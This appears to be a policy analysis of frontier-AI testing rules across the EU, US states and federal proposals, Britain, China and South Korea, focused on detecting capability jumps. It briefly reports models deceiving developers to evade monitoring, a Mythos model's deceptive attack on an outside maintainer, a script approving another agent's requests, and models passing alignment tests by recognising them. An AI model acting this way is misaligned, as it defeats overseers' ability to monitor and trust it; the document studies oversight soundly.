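The breadth of the exemption matters a great deal for capability jumps before release. If it is broad, the Code's rules on testing during training and internal use would rest mainly on companies' voluntary commitments. A company that left the Code could argue that the law required nothing of it until it was ready to sell the model. If the exemption is narrow, the AI Office could act when a company failed to prepare for a dangerous ability that appeared during training.

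### Has the EU weakened the rules, and can it enforce them?

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. This postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on how people use a system, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The summary in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists no delay to the duties for models with systemic risk, and enforcement of those duties began on schedule.

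Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the amendments. In 2025 the chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. By June 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs wanted faster hiring and higher pay, and pointed to UK AISI, which had recruited leading specialists from AI companies. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and proposed a foresight unit to do so.

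Such a unit would be particularly useful for anticipating jumps. In its Model Reports, a company must describe how it expects its models to change over the next six months and tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks, such as a much more efficient design. If several companies reported similar advances, a specialist who read all the reports could anticipate a jump that no single company had recognised. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel may be its best chance of learning about a jump in a model that a company uses only internally.

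## What do American state laws require?

California nearly required tests by law in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's testing duties began to apply. Senate Bill 1047 covered models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

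Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, objecting that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. California then passed a less demanding law, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

None of the three bans the release of a dangerous model. New York's legislature passed such a ban (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*), but Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers agreed to rewrite the act. She complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten version largely follows California's law.

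### Who has to comply, and what counts as a catastrophe?

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold and about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, but test-time compute does not.

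Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have to report serious incidents and publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it would not have to publish the results of any safety tests.

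Lawmakers raised California's original $100 million revenue threshold to meet objections, according to a late California State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department now makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, so California could be slow to respond if a better training method produced dangerous abilities with less compute.

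A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
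- evading the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight matters for jumps like Mythos Preview's. If a criminal gang directed an attack on a hospital but used a model to find and exploit flaws in the hospital's software, the attack might fall outside the definition, however much the model had helped. Expert-level help with a nerve agent, however, would count even if people made every decision.

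### Does any of these laws set a test that a model must pass?

Each law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. None of the laws specifies a benchmark, a passing score, a token budget or an interval between tests. An early analysis of SB 53 by a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

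New York's wording is a little stricter. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. This gives New York's regulator a better argument for rejecting a vague framework.

The states don't specify tests, but they require a company to follow its own framework, which gives its promises legal force. If a developer promises in its framework to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, it can face a fine for skipping a test. Even Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 could have been a violation if the deadline had been part of such a framework. A company that promises to test "where appropriate" takes much less risk, so the laws give companies some reason to avoid precise commitments.

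A developer can also drop a promise from its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have removed its fourfold trigger this way without breaking any of the three laws.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can state that no outside evaluators did. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This bars a company from inventing a test result but still allows it to report a weak test truthfully.

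### Start dates, deadlines and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or another schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
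| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

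Published accounts of New York's law differ because some describe the original act. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write that New York's law has a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk and a $100 million threshold for training cost. Neither threshold is in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The amendment also changed the effective date from 90 days after the act became law to 1 January 2027.

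Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains no general start date. Illinois bills that pass before June take effect the following January by default, and lawyers at two firms give 1 January 2027 as the Act's start date. The Act delays only the framework and the audit until 2028.

The summaries of internal-use risk are the only regular reports from which a state can learn about a model before its release. But a developer only has to summarize "any assessment" of these risks, not carry out a new one every three months. If it hasn't assessed its newest model, it may have nothing to send. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses internal risks, so a specific commitment there could close this gap. The summaries are confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

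Incident reports are less useful for detecting jumps. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. New York's lawmakers wrote that incident reporting would help the government monitor the situation "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but a new capability alone is not an incident under their definition.

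Even some alarming behaviour would probably not qualify. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project in July caused no known harm, and its deception targeted an outside maintainer rather than Anthropic. The Mythos Preview script that approved a second agent's requests is a closer case. Someone would have to judge whether the script was deceptive and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

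The penalties are small for the largest companies. A $3 million penalty is 0.03% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, whereas the EU can fine the same developer up to 3%. Bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply, at least with duties whose results the public can see.

Developers offer the same models nationwide, so the three laws may still serve as what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a de facto national standard, though Congress could override the laws.

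### What does the Illinois audit check?

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

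The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks and reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible. It guarantees the auditor access to the necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't specifically mention access to the models.

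Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 12 steps of a simulated 20-step cyberattack, and commits the company to testing every six months with 2.5 million tokens. Its newest model completes nine steps. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test on time and reported the result accurately. The company could still pass its audit even if the model would complete 15 steps with 50 million tokens, because it tested the model the way its framework required.

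An audit could be somewhat more demanding if the auditor takes the rule against misleading statements seriously. To decide whether a company misled the public by calling a risk low, the auditor would need to examine the evidence for that claim. But the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives companies a lot of leeway, especially while experts disagree about how to measure the risk.

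Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers this argument weak. It does seem weak against an audit of whether a company kept its own promises, because that doesn't require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. It would be stronger against a law that required auditors to certify a model as safe.

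Two other states, California and New York, considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. California's bill would have required them from 2030. New York removed its requirement after months of negotiations in which, according to the NYU centre, industry had heavy influence. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reports that a later California measure, passed around the start of September, creates a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test frontier models before release. As he describes it, the measure makes these tests available but doesn't require every developer to have one.

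### What would Massachusetts require?

The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a much stronger rule. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their frontier models for each type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The rule appears in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment offered on 23 July. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes the same 120-day rule in the bill that the Senate passed the next day.

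Evaluators would consider what the models can do, how someone could use them to cause harm and how well the safeguards work. They would also assess whether the models can automate AI research and whether this makes risks harder to monitor or control. The developer would have to give evaluators access to its most capable models, and the text doesn't limit this to models already on sale. Each evaluator would publish its report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, with redactions only for reasons such as security and trade secrets.

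Each developer would also have to publish its own risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any internal model that is materially more capable than all of them. The report would have to describe material changes in dangerous capabilities since the previous one, compare each risk with its earlier level, and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. The outside evaluators would review the report and state any disagreement. A separate annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, would check compliance with the other duties.

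The amendment comes closest to mandatory testing, but it sets no test that a model must pass. It lets evaluators choose their methods and sets no minimum token budget or number of attempts. An evaluator might rely heavily on the company's own results and add few new tests. To discourage this, the attorney general would set standards for evaluators' qualifications and could publish ratings of how rigorous their work is. Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development, so the rule would work mainly through publicity.

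The evaluators would be only partly independent of the companies. They could not depend on a developer financially, operationally or managerially, and would have to disclose their funding and any other recent work for the developer. But the developer would normally pay them unless the state found another source of money.

Anthropic supports the proposal, calling it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The proposal fits Anthropic's existing practice of publishing regular risk reports, so competitors might have to change more than Anthropic would. Google opposes the four-monthly evaluations, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) in Shopifreaks, a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information.

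OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, the company's head of state policy, compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warns that these evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear.

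The amendment doesn't require an evaluation before each release, so it wouldn't directly cause that delay. A company could release a model in the middle of a 120-day period and let the next evaluation cover it. Frequent reviews would still take staff time, and a company might postpone a launch to avoid a critical report soon afterwards. The cost looks manageable for companies of this size. Albergotti reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach required the equivalent of $400,000 in AI use. Three evaluations a year at that price would cost $1.2 million, or 0.24% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Staff would add to that cost, and a full evaluation could need more computing.

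OpenAI's objection to inconsistent state rules is stronger. If several states required evaluations on different schedules, with different definitions and access rules, developers and the small number of qualified evaluators would waste time repeating work. Other states could avoid much of this by accepting the same evaluation.

The proposal may never become law. It is part of a $575 million economic development bill with 365 outside policy sections, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026). The House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, has no rules on frontier AI. On 30 July the House rejected the Senate's text, and the two chambers appointed a conference committee of three senators and three representatives to negotiate a single version. One of the senators is Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

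Legislative rules once made 31 July the effective deadline, but lawmakers can now take up conference bills after that date (Healy 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The talks were still stuck on 3 December (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Representative Aaron Michlewitz, one of the negotiators, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Senator Michael Rodrigues was optimistic. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills don't carry over. Even if the negotiators agree, both chambers must pass the final text and Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, must accept it. The amendment's evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, four days before the session ends, so negotiators may need to choose a later date.

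### Which rules would notice a jump between annual reports?

Suppose all these rules are in force in 2028, including the Massachusetts proposal. On 1 January, a large developer reviews its framework, sends an internal-use summary, publishes a risk report and has an outside evaluation. Its best model can then complete four steps of a simulated 20-step cyberattack. On 1 March, its staff start using a successor that completes 14. The company releases the successor on 1 August.

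| Rule | When the jump could come to light | Who would learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal-use summary (three enacted laws) | About 1 April, if the company has assessed the successor | State officials |
| Massachusetts evaluation | By 30 April, with a public report up to 30 days after delivery | The company, then the public |
| Massachusetts risk report | By 29 June | The public |
| Transparency report (three enacted laws) | 1 August | The public |
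| Annual framework review | By 1 January 2029, if the company changes its framework in response | The public |
| Illinois audit | After the annual audit, if the auditor examines the relevant tests | The company, then the public |
| Incident report | Only after a qualifying incident | State officials |

The confidential summary could give the earliest warning, only a month after internal use began. But its value depends on whether the company tested the successor well and whether officials understood what a rise from four steps to 14 meant. Under the enacted laws, the public might not find out until five months after staff started using the model, and might never find out if the company didn't release it. Both Massachusetts reports would cover the model even if it were never released.

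Even under the Massachusetts schedule, if a capability jump came the day after an evaluation, almost four months could pass before the next one, and the public might wait another month for the report.

Suppose that in September an outsider builds better scaffolding that lets the released model complete 18 steps. The model hasn't changed, so the developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report. The next Massachusetts evaluation could reveal the improvement if the evaluators tried the new scaffolding. If the developer had made the improvement itself, it might have to publish a new report, depending on how its own framework defines a substantial modification.

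New York could reduce these delays without a new law, because its regulator can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The regulator could require companies to send a confidential notice within a few days of any test showing that an internal model is much more capable than the last one they reported. In this example, officials would learn of the jump in early March if the company had tested the model before its staff started using it.

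## Do national governments test models before release?

California, New York and Illinois leave testing to developers. The US federal government and the British government employ their own testers, but these testers see only the models that companies choose to show them. China requires an official check before launch, mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. South Korea requires developers to assess their own models.

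| Country | Who tests | Authority | Stage | Can the tester stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | CAISI, and the National Security Agency (NSA) for cyber skills | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary framework | Before and after release | No, but the Commerce Department has used export controls to do so |
| Britain | UK AISI | Companies' consent | Before and after release | No |
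| China | The company, then the internet regulator | Binding rules since 2023 | Before a service opens to the public | Yes |
| South Korea | The developer | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Throughout the model's life | No, but a minister can order the developer to correct a violation |

### From reporting tests to offering them

The United States first required companies to report test results to the government. President Joe Biden imposed this requirement in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their adversarial tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological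 sequences, such as DNA.

The order gave nobody the power to block a release. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, which could have shown officials a capability jump before the model was released. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became final.

CAISI, which survived the repeal, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed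 frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

These agreements are voluntary, although many websites call them mandatory. No federal law requires a developer to sign one, and CAISI can't block a model, whatever it finds.

### What became of the May executive order?

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security, and its main response to state safety laws was to try to override them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, treats Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April as the turning point. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "spiked the cortisol level", though he conceded that the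 model had advanced cyber skills.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI testing on 21 May. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

Postponing the executive order seems to have changed little. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says the same of the postponed draft. BGR, however, describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of the May draft.

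The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs agencies to create a classified benchmark of cyber skills, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". It also gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

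Unlike a compute threshold, this one can cover a model that was trained with little compute but turns out to be very good at hacking. But it covers only cyber skills, so a jump in a model's ability to help make biological weapons wouldn't trigger it. It also works only if the developer comes forward.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to "other trusted partners", which can come much earlier than the public release that news reports often cite. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so the government's window would have opened on 8 March. That is about two months earlier than if the 30 days were counted back from the general sale of Fable 5 on 9 June, but still 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview.

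### How Washington restricted models anyway

About ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from the rest. The department used an export control order, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Such controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

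On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but cited a "broader step change in capabilities" as one reason for a gradual release.

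These restrictions were a quick response to what officials saw as a jump, and they were hard for outsiders to check. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that officials were choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Whether or not Stamos is right about Fable, the government had published no standard that anyone could show the model had failed.

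CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, by July, the administration was deciding which organisations got early access to new models. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company may accept conditions that the law doesn't impose, especially after seeing a competitor lose two products overnight.

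At the start of August, the White House invited companies to review its new framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). In September, the White House reached a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published several (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

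These pledges are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before anyone has tested a model.

### What would a mandatory test without a veto do?

OpenAI wrote one of the first detailed plans for mandatory federal testing and published it on 2 June. People sometimes attribute the plan to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, because Fatima Faisal Khan, a researcher there, reprinted the text with her own criticism between the paragraphs (Khan, 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

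The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. The law would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

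Khan's main objection is that the rule would work least well when CAISI had the most models to test. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, an evaluation takes 20, and CAISI has two teams. Three companies submit models on the same day. CAISI finishes the first two evaluations on day 20 and starts the third, which would take until day 40. The third company can release its model on day 30, with the evaluation half done.

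A capability jump would make this worse. If CAISI needed harder tests for the new model, an evaluation that normally takes 20 days might take 50, so the deadline is most likely to expire on the models that most need testing. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extra 10 days would be enough in the first example, and a single team working on the new model would need an extra 20 in the second.

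More money would also help, but Khan thinks expert staff would be harder to get than computing power. A House draft at the time implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with AI companies for the same few specialists.

The lack of a veto matters even if CAISI finishes on time. If CAISI found that a model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, the developer could publish that finding and release the model anyway. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits would probably deter most companies, but as Khan points out, liability doesn't undo a catastrophe. She also recognises the counterargument that a veto would put a single government censor between a company and its customers, a worry that the June restrictions make easy to understand.

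In September, OpenAI asked Congress for measures including common testing protocols, independent assessment and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The word "gates" suggests that a model that fails can't be released, although three months earlier OpenAI had opposed giving CAISI the power to block releases. A model that recognises an alignment test could pass it without being safe.

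### Which federal proposals could stop a model?

Congress has several stronger proposals before it but has passed none. The table shows the proposals as they stood in early December 2026, along with the two companies' plans.

| Proposal | Models or developers covered | Who tests | Power to stop a model | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | No release without taking part in testing | Sponsors were pressing for a vote in September |
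| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Models above 10^26 operations, with outside verification only for the biggest spenders | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, through temporary orders | In committee, with a revised version out |
| Senate leaders' draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Government auditors, at the Commerce Secretary's request | Government, subject to challenge in federal court | Talks stalled in September |
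| OpenAI's plan | Most capable models | CAISI | None in the June blueprint | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers and their models | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government, if the model risks more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | Company proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | No release without government approval | New Senate bill |
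| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

The oldest of these is by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's testing programme, which would be mandatory for developers. Solender (2026) reported the senators' renewed push for a vote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

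The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the most fully described emergency power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it with Trahan and four others on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. Only a "very large" developer would need an outside verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company with $4 billion in revenue could therefore train a record-breaking model without an outside verifier, but it would still need a yearly compliance audit if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

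The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own framework, and the bill's summary doesn't set out a test for it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the order only with a new finding.

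These orders would cover development and internal use as well as release, so officials could act on a capability jump before the model became public. But if a company discovers that its new model is an expert hacker and keeps it on a secure server, officials might struggle to show that a catastrophe is "imminent", as the bill requires, even though someone could steal the weights. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds. Had it been law in June, it might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls as it did.

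Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks on the Senate draft. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof and send government auditors to test the products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The government could block a release, but the decision could be challenged in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

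A duty of care can adapt to a jump in capability without a new law, because what is reasonable changes when a model becomes more capable. But it gives developers little guidance in advance, and the negotiators had published no text defining "reasonable". Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico revealed in October, would have private evaluators periodically assess a company and its models. The developer could pay them as long as this didn't compromise their independence. The government could act on the risk of 50 deaths, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* makes clear, although some headlines implied it would have to wait for the deaths to occur. Someone would still have to turn test scores into an estimate of deaths or damage, which is especially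 hard in biology.

The newest proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as making the administration's current practice official. The SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest of the three, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

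The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that addresses the speed of progress. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing a model. Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to plan for but would not cover gains from better methods. A sensible rule would use both kinds of limit and require a pause for further tests if capabilities grew faster than the limit allowed.

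Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would grow 27-fold in those 18 months.

The proposals also differ on state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, and Trahan's summary lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Senate draft would also override some state rules. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the state laws and then override them, a plan it calls "reverse federalism". Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before CAISI has working tests, neither level of government will have effective rules for a while.

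By December, opinion in Congress had shifted, and none of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws. Bullock had argued for this kind of change in July. He thought an earlier House draft was the best federal framework yet, but that its override of state law would make it do more harm than good.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bills it passes. He said in September that existing powers were adequate.

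### Does Britain have a legal power to test?

UK AISI has tested more frontier models than most outside bodies, but it has no legal right to access them. It is part of the government's science and technology department and grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Each company decides how early to provide a model and how much access to give. UK AISI can warn the company and publish what it finds, but the company decides whether to release the model.

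The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. In a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was still urging companies to allow independent safety tests before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*.

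That is literally true only of models with published weights. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, but withdrawing a model can't undo an attack already carried out. Metreweli also warned of "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). She proposed crisis hotlines with China but announced no agreement, as Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) points out.

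### What do China's security assessments check?

China controls release more strictly than the other three countries. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Companies offering these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator's local offices examine the applications and can test the services themselves. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing.

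Official technical guidance from February 2024 sets pass marks, which are rare in Western law. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of questions that it should. The 5% limit is meant to discourage companies from making a chatbot that refuses everything. The guidance became the basis for a national standard in 2025.

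Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination, false information and violations of other people's rights. A model's capabilities could jump without changing its test results on these risks. Suppose a chatbot acceptably answers 950 of 1,000 questions and can complete four steps of a simulated 20-step cyberattack. If its successor gives the same 950 answers but can complete 14 steps, both pass with the same score.

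The measures also exempt companies and researchers that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't require a test before internal use. A non-binding safety framework that China published in September 2025 discusses the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping people with weapons. China can legally hold back a dangerous model, but its mandatory tests mostly cover other risks.

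### What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require?

South Korea's act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European approach. Article 32 requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds other criteria, so a model above it isn't automatically covered.

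Under South Korea's act, the developer carries out the assessment. The country has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, but the act doesn't require the institute to approve a model before release. If the minister suspects a violation, officials can demand documents and investigate, and the minister can then order the developer to stop or correct the violation. A developer that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

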